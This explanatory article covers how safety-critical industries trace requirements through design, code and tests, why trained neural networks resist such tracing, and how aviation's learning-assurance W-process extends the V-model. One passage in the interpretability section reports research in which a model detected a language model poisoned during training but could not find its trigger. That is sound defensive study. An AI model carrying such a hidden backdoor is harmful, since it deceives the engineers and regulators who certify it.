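# Assuring machine-learning components in safety-critical engineering: traceability, documentation and consistency with system records

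## The V-model, trace links and how a learned model is made

A safety-critical system, such as an aircraft, car, radiotherapy machine or chemical plant, is one whose failure can injure people or seriously damage property or the environment. Makers of these systems follow formal development processes defined in industry standards. DO-178C covers airborne software, ISO 26262 covers road vehicles, and IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems more generally. Engineers have to show how each part of a design follows from a requirement and which test confirms it. A machine-learning model fits these processes awkwardly because it gets its behaviour from data rather than from instructions an engineer wrote.

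The industries that work this way have a good safety record. The National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) puts the fatality risk of commercial jet travel in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person could take one flight a day for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also contribute to that safety, so the figure does not reflect the development process alone.

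### Down and up the V

The V-model is the usual picture of the process. Engineers break requirements down along the left side of the V, build the system at the bottom, and test it on the way up the right side, checking each level against the requirements at the same height on the left.

At the top left, the developer works out what the users need and turns those needs into system requirements, for instance that a warning must sound below a certain altitude. The engineers then divide the system into components (sensors, computers, pieces of software) and set requirements for each one. Next, they write a detailed design, precise enough that a programmer can write code from it. On the way up, unit tests check single pieces of code against the detailed design. Integration tests check that the components work together as the higher-level design prescribes, and system tests check the whole system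 against its requirements.

*Systems Engineering and ITS Project Development*, a US guide for traffic-technology projects, describes four plans that connect the two sides of the V. A unit test plan connects the detailed design to unit testing, and a subsystem verification plan connects the high-level design to subsystem testing. Above them, a system verification plan connects the system requirements to system acceptance, and a validation plan connects the concept of operations to validation. Engineers who draft these plans alongside the requirements tend to notice requirements that nobody could test.

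The V-model is appealing largely because it helps engineers catch mistakes early, when they cost far less to fix than after the code exists. *Developing High Assurance Avionics Systems with the SCR Requirements Method* (Bharadwaj and Heitmeyer, 2000) describes how engineers at the aerospace company Rockwell found 28 errors, many of them serious, in the requirements for a flight guidance system. They found a third of the errors while writing the requirements in a formal notation, a third through an automatic consistency check, and the rest by simulating the specification, none of which required finished code.

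Verification checks that a system meets its requirements. Validation checks that the system meets the need behind those requirements, and so that the requirements were the right ones. FHWA, the US highway agency, makes the same distinction between testing against requirements and validating against needs. Suppose a requirement calls for a warning at 2,000 feet above sea level, and the warning sounds at exactly that height. The system passes verification, but the warning is useless on a route across a plateau 5,000 feet high, and only validation will reveal that.

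### Trace links

To put the V-model into practice, someone has to record which design elements, code and tests go with each requirement. Each such record is a trace link, and engineers must be able to follow it in both directions. Trace links connect system artefacts, which are controlled engineering records such as requirements, architecture models, hazard analyses, interface descriptions and test reports. A requirement may have several tests, some of which may also cover other requirements. Projects often keep the links in a matrix, where an empty cell is a warning that something is missing.

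NASA's *SWE-052* specifies which trace links a project must maintain for each class of software. For the three highest classes, project managers must maintain links from higher-level requirements to software requirements, from software requirements to design components, and from design components to code. They must also link the software requirements to system hazards, verification activities and non-conformances (recorded failures to comply). For the lower Class D, only these last three links are compulsory.

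The most obvious use of trace links is to show that every requirement has been through design, code and test. A requirement with no test leaves a gap in the matrix.

Engineers can also follow the links backwards, from code to requirement, to find functions not covered by any requirement. NASA calls such elements orphans. The project team and its assurance staff have to decide whether an orphan is necessary, and if it is, they add the missing requirement. An unnecessary orphan adds complexity and another possible source of faults.

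Engineers also use trace links to find the design, code and tests that may need to change when a customer changes a requirement. Without the links, they would have to rely on memory or redo everything. A regulator who took no part in the project can use the same links to audit the result, by picking one safety requirement and following it to the test report.

A trace link records somebody's judgement that two things belong together, and a careless engineer can link a requirement to a poor test. There is also the question of why such records should justify confidence. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), written for the US aviation regulator, reconstructs the argument implicit in DO-178C. For the least critical software with any objectives to meet, the guidance treats software requirements as a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements if they are accurate and consistent,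 comply with the system requirements, and trace back to them. Holloway and Graydon found no explanation, in the guidance or its supporting documents, of why those properties are enough. The case for traceability seems to rest more on good sense and long practice than on an explicit argument.

### An altitude switch followed to its test

Bharadwaj and Heitmeyer specify a small avionics system that switches on a device when the aircraft descends below 2,000 feet, unless an inhibit signal prevents it.

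The requirement is first written as if the altitude were known perfectly. The switch turns the device on when the altitude *becomes* lower than the threshold, provided that there is no inhibit signal and the device is off. An aircraft parked on a low airfield is already below the 2,000-foot threshold and does not cross it, so the device stays off.

The specification then describes the hardware, which includes three altimeters. One is analogue and reports only whether the aircraft is above or below the threshold, while the other two are digital and report altitude in feet. Each also signals whether its reading is valid. The software requirements cover three modules. The first uses the readings to estimate whether the aircraft is low, the second applies the switching rule, and the third drives the power output. Finally, the specification requires a fault light to go on if all three altimeters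 fail for more than two seconds, or if the device does not come on within two seconds.

A project would carry the chain on into code and tests. The identifiers and the lower rows here are illustrative.

| Record | Content |
|---|---|
| System requirement SYS-12 | Switch the device on when the aircraft descends below 2,000 ft, unless inhibited |
| Software requirement SW-31 | When the altitude estimate changes to "below", with no inhibit signal and the device off, request power |
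| Detailed design D-7 | Switch-logic unit, with its inputs, output and timing |
| Source code | The function that implements D-7 |
| Test case T-31a | Descend from 2,100 to 1,900 ft, no inhibit signal, device off; expect a power request |
| Test procedure P-31 | Script that feeds simulated altimeter readings to the target computer |
| Test result | Pass, with date and software version |

Aviation treats the last three rows as separate items because the link to each supports a different check. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), a guide to the current edition of the aviation standard, explains that the link from requirement to test case is used to check that tests cover every requirement. Engineers use the link from case to procedure to confirm that they have turned every case into something runnable, and the link from procedure to result to confirm that they ran it. If the customer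 later moves the threshold to 2,500 feet, the engineers start at SYS-12 and follow the links to a number in the code and a test case that no longer makes sense.

The three altimeters may also disagree, and SYS-12 contains no rule for that case. The engineers have to invent one, perhaps that two agreeing readings outweigh the third. This rule is a derived requirement, which means it arises from a design decision and specifies behaviour beyond the higher-level requirements. Under DO-178C, developers must record the reason for each derived requirement and pass it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. The assessors need to see this one because a bad voting rule could reject the only correct reading and leave the device off at 500 feet.

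### Assurance levels, coverage and configuration control

An assurance level sets how rigorously software must be developed, based on how severe a failure would be. DO-178C has levels A to E, where A covers software that could contribute to a catastrophe and E covers software that has no effect on safety and no objectives to meet. Cars have automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) A to D, with D the strictest, and industry has safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. The National Academies suggest SIL 1 for traffic lights at an intersection. Under *AC 20-115D* (2017), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), developers should satisfy every objective for their software's level and produce the records that demonstrate it.

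A level governs how people develop the software and does not measure how often the software fails. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain why in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*. Statistical quality control works well for physical devices but does not carry over to software, and at the time nobody had defined objective test measures of software quality. Conclusions drawn from tests alone are risky unless the tests cover every possible input, so engineers rely on a disciplined process and on measures of how thorough the tests were.

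One of those measures is structural coverage, which is how much of the code's structure the tests written from the requirements have exercised. It is needed because programmers can meet the same requirement with different code. Hayhurst and colleagues mention a program that monitors a stop light. One programmer's code checks whether the red lamp is on, while another's checks whether green and yellow are both off. Both versions give the same result in normal operation, but when a power cut leaves every lamp dark, the second reports red. A tester working only from the requirement may not think to test for a power cut.

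The altitude switch shows how the grades of coverage differ. Its rule switches the device on if the aircraft has just dropped below the threshold, there is no inhibit signal, and the device is off. Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once, which a single test that switches the device on may achieve. Decision coverage also requires a test in which the rule is false, for example because the aircraft stays above the threshold. Both tests would pass even if the programmer had forgotten the inhibit signal.

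Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) closes that gap by requiring tests to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. For this rule, that takes four tests, one of them with the inhibit signal on. MC/DC needs at least *n* + 1 tests for *n* inputs, whereas trying every combination needs 2<sup>*n*</sup>. With 36 inputs, the MC/DC minimum is 37 tests, while the full set is about 69 billion and would take about 22 years at a hundred tests a second. Aviation requires statement coverage at levels A to C, decision coverage at A and B, and MC/DC at A only.

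When tests leave some code unrun, the engineers ask why no requirement led there, rather than just writing a test to run it. They may have missed a test or failed to write down a derived requirement, or the code may be something that should not be in the program. Coverage analysis can therefore expose unrequested functions even where somebody has filled in the trace matrix carelessly.

All these records depend on configuration management, which means labelling each version of each item, controlling changes, and keeping enough to rebuild any past version. A baseline is a fixed set of versions that belong together, and Holloway and Graydon note that without baselines nobody could establish traceability. The tools need the same control, because two versions of a compiler can turn the same source code into slightly different programs.

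A safety claim holds only under certain conditions. The operational design domain (ODD) states the operating conditions under which a system or component is designed to work. For a self-driving system, these might be freeways, daylight and good weather. A learned component is the bounded part of a system that contains one or more trained models and the data processing they need. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, treats an ODD as mandatory for the learned component itself. A vehicle and a component inside it may therefore have different ODDs, and engineers have to keep the two consistent.

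### How engineers train a model

In supervised learning, engineers give a training program many examples of inputs paired with correct outputs, and the program adjusts a mathematical function until the function reproduces the pairing. *Implementing requirements using ML*, by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, gives the example of a self-driving car for the United Kingdom, whose engineers use the car's requirements to derive requirements for a model that classifies British road signs.

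The engineers first collect pictures of signs, and add altered or artificial images where a situation is too rare, expensive or dangerous to photograph. People then label the pictures with the right answers. If the model must also find objects, an annotator draws a box around each one and names its class. The National Academies warn that missing boxes and wrong labels can make the finished model perform worse.

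The engineers next divide the data into a training set for fitting the model, a validation set for comparing versions and adjusting settings during development, and a test set that they do not use until the end. Ashmore and colleagues call this last set verification data and want it produced independently of the training data, possibly with difficult cases deliberately included. The National Academies would have a separate team specify and collect it. The term "validation" is easy to misread because in machine learning it means a routine check by the developers themselves, while in systems engineering it means assessing whether the system meets its users' needs.

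Fitting comes next. A model is a function *f*(*x*; *w*), where *x* is the input, such as an image, and *w* stands for the weights, which are adjustable numbers and may run into the millions. For *N* training examples with inputs *x*<sub>*i*</sub> and labels *y*<sub>*i*</sub>, a typical training program tries to make the average error, or loss, small:

*L*(*w*) = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ℓ(*f*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>; *w*), *y*<sub>*i*</sub>)

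Here ℓ measures how wrong one answer is. For a neural network, the program usually works through small batches of examples and adjusts every weight slightly after each batch to reduce the loss. The engineers choose the kind of model, the size of the adjustments and other settings called hyperparameters, but nobody writes the individual weights, so the link from design to code has no obvious counterpart inside the model.

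A low loss on the training set may mean only that the model has memorised its examples, so the engineers also measure its errors on the test set. If these exceed what the requirements allow, the engineers go back to the training settings or the data. This repetition is normal. Ashmore and colleagues describe the whole activity as experimentation, which differs from the V-model's orderly sequence of steps.

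Once the results are good enough, the engineers freeze the model, which means they stop changing the weights and give the version an identifier. The trained model often cannot run efficiently on the small computer in a car or an aircraft, so engineers convert it into an inference model, for example by storing the weights with fewer digits and compiling it for the target chip. The converted model may give slightly different answers, and EASA, the European aviation regulator, includes a separate verification of it among the training stages it adds to the V-model. The engineers then connect the inference model to the sensors and the rest of the system, which must tolerate an occasional wrong answer.

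### Frozen and learning models

Some models keep adjusting their weights in service, while others are frozen before release. The FAA's roadmap for AI safety assurance calls the first kind "learning" AI and the second "learned" AI, and calls for separate assurance methods for the two. The version of a learned model in service is the one that engineers tested, and Urban Air Mobility News quotes the agency's view that its assurance can take place within system design and validation. A learning model changes after testing, so its test results no longer fully describe it. *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, quotes the agency's warning that such a model may adapt in ways that degrade its performance and weaken its original safety profile.

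A frozen model may still need to be replaced. New kinds of vehicle appear on roads and new diseases appear in hospitals, and the National Academies conclude that systems in such open surroundings need repeated data collection and retraining. Ashmore and colleagues say that some applications may need weekly or even nightly updates. Each offline retraining produces another frozen version, which engineers can test and record before anyone relies on it. From here on, "model" means a frozen model unless otherwise stated.

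## Whether requirements can be traced into a trained model

Engineers can follow the altitude-switch requirement down to a line of code that somebody wrote in order to meet it. In a trained model, the same search ends at a file of numbers produced by a training program. Many aviation engineers conclude that existing certification methods are not enough for machine learning. Their argument has four steps:

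1. Under existing standards, people write each low-level element of a design to satisfy a requirement.
2. Nobody writes the weights of a trained model in that way.
3. So no trace link runs from a requirement to a weight.
4. So existing methods cannot give the required confidence by themselves.

The last step also depends on a claim missing from the list, which is that confidence in software comes from its trace links.

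### The statement of concerns

In 2019, SAE International, which publishes standards for aircraft and cars, and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation equipment standards, formed a joint committee on AI. In 2021 the committee published a statement of concerns, which SAE titled *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988) and EUROCAE titled *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (ER-022). The committee reviewed the then-current software, hardware and system standards and assessed whether they were compatible with a typical machine-learning project. EUROCAE describes the document as a gap analysis of how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used".

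SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's presentation to the FAA, summarises the gap in a way similar to the four steps above. In conventional engineering, people design software and hardware from requirements and models, other people can read and audit the result, and the source code is traceable to functional requirements. In machine learning, engineering starts from data. People cannot directly understand the design of a complex model, and a machine develops its low-level design, which is "not directly traceable to functional needs".

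In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, report the statement's conclusion that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. This is weaker than claiming that a learned model cannot be certified, and the committee went on to draft a standard for certifying one. The first issue of that standard goes only up to level C.

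### Numbers in place of code

The first premise is only roughly true. Compilers, not people, produce the machine code that runs on an aircraft, and DO-178C already has a category, parameter data items, for data that affects a program's behavior from outside its code, such as configuration tables and databases. A file of weights seems to fit this category.

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) considered and rejected this option in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*. Developers who use a parameter file must verify all the behaviour that results from its contents. They can do that for a short table, but Dmitriev and colleagues think it impossible for a large network that nobody can interpret. So the obstacle is mainly that nobody can verify everything the network does, rather than that a machine produced its parameters.

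### A network with a purpose for every weight

Suppose that a monitor has to report how far two altimeters disagree. If the readings are *a* and *b*, this small neural network meets the requirement exactly:

*y* = relu(*a* − *b*) + relu(*b* − *a*)

The function relu(*z*) returns *z* when *z* is positive and zero otherwise. The first unit gives *a* a weight of 1 and *b* a weight of −1, so it outputs *a* − *b* when *a* is larger and zero otherwise. The second unit has the opposite weights, so it outputs *b* − *a* when *b* is larger. The output adds the two units with weights of 1, so the network computes |*a* − *b*|. For readings of 2,100 and 1,900 feet, the units give 200 and 0, and the network outputs 200. An engineer could write down the purpose of all six weights and link each one to the requirement.

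The second premise is therefore false of neural networks in general, but it holds for weights produced by training, and even this small function shows why. A training program given only readings and correct answers need not arrive at 1 and −1, because tripling the first unit's input weights and dividing its output weight by three would give the same answers. *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks* (2018) contains another construction, |*x*| = 2 relu(*x*) − *x*, which needs only one relu unit and a direct connection. If the network had spare units, the program could also spread the calculation across several of them. An engineer could still work out what each of six weights does after training, but could not do this for millions.

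Since November 2026, several groups have shown that language models can write weights on purpose, much as a person could write the six above. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote for the video game Breakout. In one network, all but 815 of the 20,486 weights were zero. Two language models independently translated an Astra network back into Python, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

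*Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Oksanen, 2026) also applies the technique to a real tractor. Two language models wrote the 253 parameters of a steering network, starting from zeros. The resulting controllers were sparse, had a structure familiar from control engineering, and steered the tractor without intervention. Oksanen contrasts them with trained controllers, in which nobody can explain why any given parameter has its value.

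When each weight in a network was written for a known reason, an engineer can also trace an error to the weight that caused it. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 15 networks from plain-language specifications and proved 12 of them exact for every input in a stated domain. One of the 12 computes the day of the week. At first it was off by one day for every date because the language model had written one constant as 4 instead of 5, and correcting that constant fixed the network.

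But this route is of limited use to the engineers who most want machine learning. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that for a stand-alone rule, the program is simpler than a network, and *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reaches the same view about games. Goworek and colleagues also asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task for which nobody has a short list of rules. Astra's networks averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82%, and ordinary training of the same architecture gave 97%. For tasks like this one, engineers still have to fit the weights to data, so the second premise holds.

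### Full coverage from one test

A single test can achieve full structural coverage of the same six-weight network. A programmer would normally write relu once, as a function with one branch that returns *z* if *z* is positive and zero if it is not, and call it twice. In a test with *a* = 2,100 and *b* = 1,900, the first call takes the positive branch and the second takes the other, so the test executes every line and both branch outcomes. Since the branch depends on one condition, the test also satisfies MC/DC, the coverage measure that aviation requires only for its most critical software. Any test in which *a* and *b* differ achieves the same coverage.

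Suppose the second unit's weight on *b* is 0.5 instead of 1. The test still passes, because the second unit outputs zero either way. With the readings swapped, the first unit outputs zero and the second computes −1,900 + 1,050, which is negative, so it outputs zero too. The monitor then shows perfect agreement between altimeters that are 200 feet apart, even though the coverage report is complete.

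Unexecuted code is a useful clue in ordinary software, but code that runs a neural network offers almost no such clues because it does the same simple arithmetic whatever the network is for. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are data, so coverage tools do not count them as lines of code. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input covered all of a network's code. A project could therefore learn very little from meeting the coverage objectives.

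Researchers have proposed coverage measures that count neurons instead of lines of code. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) compares such measures, including some that adapt MC/DC by requiring each neuron in one layer to independently affect each neuron in the next. Even the simpler rule that every neuron must become active would expose the wrong weight in the altimeter monitor, because it would require a second test with *b* above *a*.

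The rule works well there because each neuron has a known function. If a neuron in a trained network stays inactive through every test, the engineers have no requirement specifying when it should activate. They can add more varied tests, but they cannot tell whether they have found a missing test, a missing requirement or a function nobody asked for.

### What a project loses without the link

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) gives three reasons why requirements do not map onto parameters. First, a model may have millions of parameters, and different inputs activate different subsets, so nobody can follow one parameter's effect on the output. Second, parameter values come from examples rather than from physics or a requirement. Third, some models build intermediate representations of their input that people cannot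 interpret.

How much this matters depends on the assurance level. Dmitriev and colleagues propose treating the trained model as the low-level requirements from which programmers write the code. At Level D, DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements, so a project can meet every objective that applies. The fourth premise fails at that level, but only because the standard requires so little there.

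At Level C the objectives do apply. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), which analyses compliance for a network that reads airport signs, identifies two that the missing link affects: that low-level requirements trace to high-level ones, and that developers identify derived low-level requirements and report them to the safety assessment. The altimeter voting rule was a derived requirement, and the assessors could examine it because an engineer knew they had invented it. A network may have acquired a comparable rule in training without anyone knowing.

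Engineers can trace a requirement to training data, learning settings and test cases, but *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that they typically cannot trace it to the part of the model that meets it. Even when every test passes, they can show only that the model handles particular examples correctly, not that it meets the requirement in general. With conventional code, a reviewer can read a comparison with 2,000 feet and see that it treats 1,999 and 1,500 feet alike.

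### Moving the link to the data or the boundary

One response, which Durand and colleagues recommend, is to link requirements to the data. The training program computes the weights from examples, so the examples largely take the place of source code in ordinary software. If a runway detector has to work at dusk, its engineers would link that requirement to dusk pictures in the training and test sets, and a condition with no pictures would appear as an empty cell in the traceability matrix. If they also record the starting weights, the random seeds and the software versions, they can in theory rebuild the same model. An auditor could then trace a requirement to something that people chose and can inspect.

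However, data do not determine a model the way source code determines a program. Durand and colleagues acknowledge that engineers could design many different models from the same data. Suppose *a* is never below *b* in the altimeter examples. The formula *y* = *a* − *b* then fits every example perfectly, and each example is correctly linked to the requirement, but the monitor gives a negative disagreement whenever *b* is higher than *a*.

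A fault flag that is always zero in the training data causes a similar problem. Gradient training adjusts the weight on an input in proportion to the input's value, so the error never moves the flag's weight from its random starting point. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a network cannot learn about an input that is never active in training from more data in the same range. Engineers need a data requirement that covers the missing condition, which they can write only after someone has identified that condition.

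Another proposal is to stop tracing at the boundary of the learned component, which the SAE and EUROCAE draft treats "as a single entity for assurance purposes". Engineers would trace requirements to the whole component and test it as a unit. They already treat many physical parts this way. For example, they do not trace a car's stopping distance to individual grains of steel in a brake disc. In the landing system that Durand and colleagues describe, conventional software also monitors and limits the network's output, and the network does not directly operate the aircraft's controls.

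The comparison with steel is weakest on predictability. A slightly warmer disc brakes almost as well as before, but Durand and colleagues list large changes in output from small changes in input among the major failure modes of learned models. Tracing requirements only to the component's boundary also doesn't help engineers find orphans, because an unrequested function inside the component has no separate record. Stopping at the boundary is sensible if the surrounding system can catch a wrong answer in time. A monitor can reject a runway position that jumps half a mile between two frames, but it may accept a wrong position that is steady and plausible.

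### Reading the weights

If people could read trained networks, the third premise would be false. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a network do, and as of late 2026 they disagree about how much they can learn this way.

Cammarata makes the hopeful case in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. Researchers had long believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. The best-known evidence was a neuron in an older image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes this to the model's architecture and weak tools. Almost no neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after ordinary architectural improvements, with the same size and training data. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. Evidence from image models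 matters here because aviation mostly wants networks for vision.

Two of the largest interpretability research groups have set less ambitious goals. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at the AI company Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, from trying to fully understand a network's mechanisms towards safety work that could prove useful within about 18 months.

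Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used single neurons in language models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped auditors find hidden behaviours.

A backward trace should reveal unrequested functions, and Goworek and colleagues tested something close to this. In all 10 runs, Astra read the raw weights of small language models and identified one that had been poisoned during training. It never found the trigger or described the malicious behaviour. An assurance team with that result would know that something was wrong with the component, but would have nothing specific to report to the safety assessors.

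Even in a fully legible network, labeling a neuron "responds to runway edges" and linking it to a requirement would only explain a part that already exists. Engineers would still have to show that the label covers everything the neuron does and that the neurons together meet the requirement. For now, interpretability can help engineers investigate a suspicious model, but it cannot supply the links needed for a trace matrix.

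### Replacing traceability with other evidence

The remaining reply is to accept the third premise but deny that the fourth follows. Traceability is a means of showing, among other things, that the software meets each requirement and does nothing else. Holloway and Graydon could not find an explicit argument in the aviation guidance for why its tracing and refinement rules are enough, so it would be odd to treat trace links as the only possible way to gain confidence in the software.

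Durand and colleagues build on this idea. They choose not to examine the model's internals and compare their approach to hardware certification, where performance matters more than an explanation of every part. The applicant sets a permitted probability of failure, keeps a test set the developers have never seen, and estimates how often the model fails across its operating conditions. They argue that two records, the finished model and the certification data, are enough for this.

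The FAA also seems to lean towards evaluating the deployed product. Bezzecchi and colleagues report its concern that the draft SAE and EUROCAE standard emphasises the development process over such evaluation. But they also report that the FAA expects applicants to show that AI decisions are traceable to requirements. Tracing a decision to a requirement is easier than tracing a weight to one, but performance figures alone are not enough to do it.

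Performance evidence can replace the forward use of trace links fairly well when the permitted failure rate is not extremely low. An illustrative hazard table by Durand and colleagues allows one missed runway in 10,000 approaches, a rate that statistical testing can plausibly support. It also allows one catastrophic failure in a billion, and Durand and colleagues accept that real flights cannot establish rates that would require a prohibitive number of tests. Tests are also a poor substitute for the backward use, because people design them around the functions and conditions they have thought of. The appeal to performance evidence is the most convincing of the four replies at Levels C and D, but it does not resolve most of the difficulty at Levels A and B.

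### Approximating a known function and interpreting a picture

The argument is much weaker against a network that approximates an existing algorithm or table. The score table for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu takes up more than two gigabytes, which is too much for certified avionics, so engineers have trained small networks to replace it. Collins Aerospace likewise used a compact network to replace a slow algorithm that recommends cruising altitudes.

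In such cases a reference answer exists for every input. If *g* is the original algorithm and *f* the network, the engineers can require

|*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| ≤ ε for every *x* in the operational design domain

where ε is the largest error they can accept. They trace the system requirement to *g* in the ordinary way, and this inequality links *g* to the network. No weight needs a purpose of its own. The engineers can compute as many correct answers as they like, including for situations too dangerous to fly.

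Engineers must still account for the inputs between the tests. For some small networks, they can prove that the bound holds for every input. Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified a network that routes internet addresses for all 2<sup>32</sup> possible addresses in 23 seconds. Durand and colleagues say that formal verification has worked on ACAS Xu but is slow and does not extend to the larger models that aviation needs. Engineers also have to choose ε with care. If the table scores "climb" at 10.0 and "descend" at 10.1, an error of 0.1 in each score can reverse the advice. The network can also be no better than *g*, so any mistake in the original algorithm carries over to it.

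A perception network has no *g*, because nobody can write down the function that takes the brightness of a million pixels and returns the position of a runway. If somebody could, there would be little reason to train a network. The nearest thing to a reference is a person's label for a picture, which covers only that picture.

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, found a similar divide when they gave Astra 1,461 problems in building, repairing and analysing small networks. Astra solved all 448 problems in which the supplied weights alone determined the right answer. It solved 514 of the 742 (69%) in which the answer depended on how a network behaved on real data that Astra had not seen. All the networks were small, so size does not explain the difference.

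Engineers can state the requirement for a runway detector in terms of runways, weather and distance, but not in terms of pixels. When the aircraft encounters a view that nobody has photographed, the argument for trusting the network's answer is an inference from the pictures that people collected and labeled.

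## How aviation extends the V-model to cover training

Engineers cannot trace a requirement into the weights of a trained network, so aviation regulators and manufacturers have mostly concentrated on how people choose the data, set up the training, test the result and convert it for the aircraft. They have tried to control these activities as strictly as design and coding. EASA calls this learning assurance, meaning planned activities that show, with adequate confidence, that developers found and corrected the errors in a learning process. Under EASA's definition, the finished component must also meet its requirements at a stated level of performance. It must generalise, giving good answers for inputs that were not in the training data, and it must be robust, so that a little blur or noise in the input does not spoil the answer.

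### The W-shaped process

The process behind learning assurance came out of a joint study by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight-control software. The study ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and examined a landing-guidance system. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports on a second project, which ran until May 2021 and used a system that detects other aircraft. The second project covered topics the first had mostly left aside, especially how to move a system from the developers' computers to the aircraft. Daedalean helped to design the process while planning to sell such systems, so it was likely to apply to have them certified.

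A machine-learning component needs two Vs, so aviation extends the V-model into a W. In the first V, engineers work from the requirements through the data to training, then test the trained model. In the second, they convert that model to run on the aircraft's computer and test the converted version, ending with a check against the original requirements.

The top of the W, where engineers write and verify requirements for the whole system, is the same as in the V-model. The activities added for machine learning lie below a dotted line in EASA's diagram. The conventional parts of the system go through an ordinary V at the same time. EASA expects engineers to repeat some stages many times, although the diagram suggests a single pass.

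### From requirements to a trained model

Before the first stage, the applicant writes a plan explaining how it will meet each learning-assurance objective and how the new stages fit into its existing development process.

The team then writes requirements for the learned component. Many are the usual requirements for functions, safety, security and interfaces. Because the component is learned, EASA adds requirements that it, or something next to it, monitor whether conditions are inside the operational design domain, detect unfamiliar inputs, and record data in service.

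EASA separates the operational domain of the whole system from the ODD of the learned component, and expects a trace link between matching parameters. Suppose an aircraft may land in visibility down to two kilometres, but its runway detector works reliably only above five kilometres. The component's range is then narrower than the system's, and the rest of the system has to cover the difference. The component's ODD may also include parameters with no counterpart at aircraft level, such as camera contrast or blur from vibration. Engineers occasionally make a range wider than the system needs because the extra data improve the model. Experts in the aircraft system and in the model review all the ranges.

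The team also writes requirements for the data, and then collects, labels and divides data that meet them.

EASA treats preparation for training as a separate stage. The team chooses the kind of model, the loss function, the weight initialization method, the hyperparameters and the training computers, and records the performance it expects on each data set. It also has to explain how the loss function relates to the performance measures in the requirements. This matters because the average loss can fall while the model gets worse on a small group of images, for example those taken at dusk, and the model could then fail a requirement for performance at dusk.

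An applicant who wants to use the training software as part of the evidence must qualify it, which means showing that it works reliably. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA would prefer applicants to rely as little as possible on the training environment and concentrate on the finished model.

During training, the team compares versions of the model on the validation set and picks one. Cima and colleagues correct some wording in the 2020 study that seemed to include the test set in this comparison. Suppose a team trains 50 models that each miss 2% of runways, and tests them all on the same 1,000 pictures. Each model should miss about 20. If their errors are independent, the luckiest model will typically miss only about 11, and a team that keeps it will think it misses about 1.1% of runways when it really misses 2%. Cima and colleagues allow teams to try several models on the test set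 only under careful control, because doing so could otherwise invalidate the performance guarantees.

The team then runs the chosen model on the test set, measures how often the model fails, and looks for conditions in which failures are common. The people who assess the safety of the whole system need both results.

### From the trained model to the aircraft

The second descent begins when engineers convert the trained model into the inference model. They then test the inference model, because it is the version that runs on the aircraft. They measure its accuracy again and check ordinary software properties such as memory use and running time, since a correct runway position is of little use if it arrives two seconds late.

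The next step is independent data and learning verification, EASA's term for what the 2020 study called data verification. Reviewers check that the team used the data correctly at every stage and that the data match the requirements. They might find, for instance, that pictures from one landing were in both the training set and the test set, which would make the test results look better than they should. Engineers then verify the component and the system against their requirements in the usual way.

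The table below follows an imaginary runway detector through these stages. All the names and figures are illustrative.

| Stage | Record it leaves | Runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Plan for learning assurance | How the team will meet each objective |
| Component requirements | Requirements, ODD parameters and data requirements | MLC-7: find the runway at dusk from three miles away |
| Data management | Three data sets, with sources, labelling rules and checks | 60,000 pictures, 9,000 of them at dusk |
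| Learning process management | Model architecture, training settings and expected results | Image network, loss function, starting-weight method |
| Training | Trained model and validation results | RD-14, the best of 14 versions |
| Learning process verification | Test results and known failures | More misses on wet runways |
| Implementation | Inference model and description of the conversion | RD-14 with shorter numbers, compiled for the aircraft's chip |
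| Inference model verification | Accuracy, timing and memory results on the target | Same test pictures, 40 milliseconds each |
| Independent data and learning verification | Review of how the team used the data | Twelve pictures found in two sets; team repeats the test |
| Requirements verification | Test results against component and system requirements | Simulated and real approaches at dusk |

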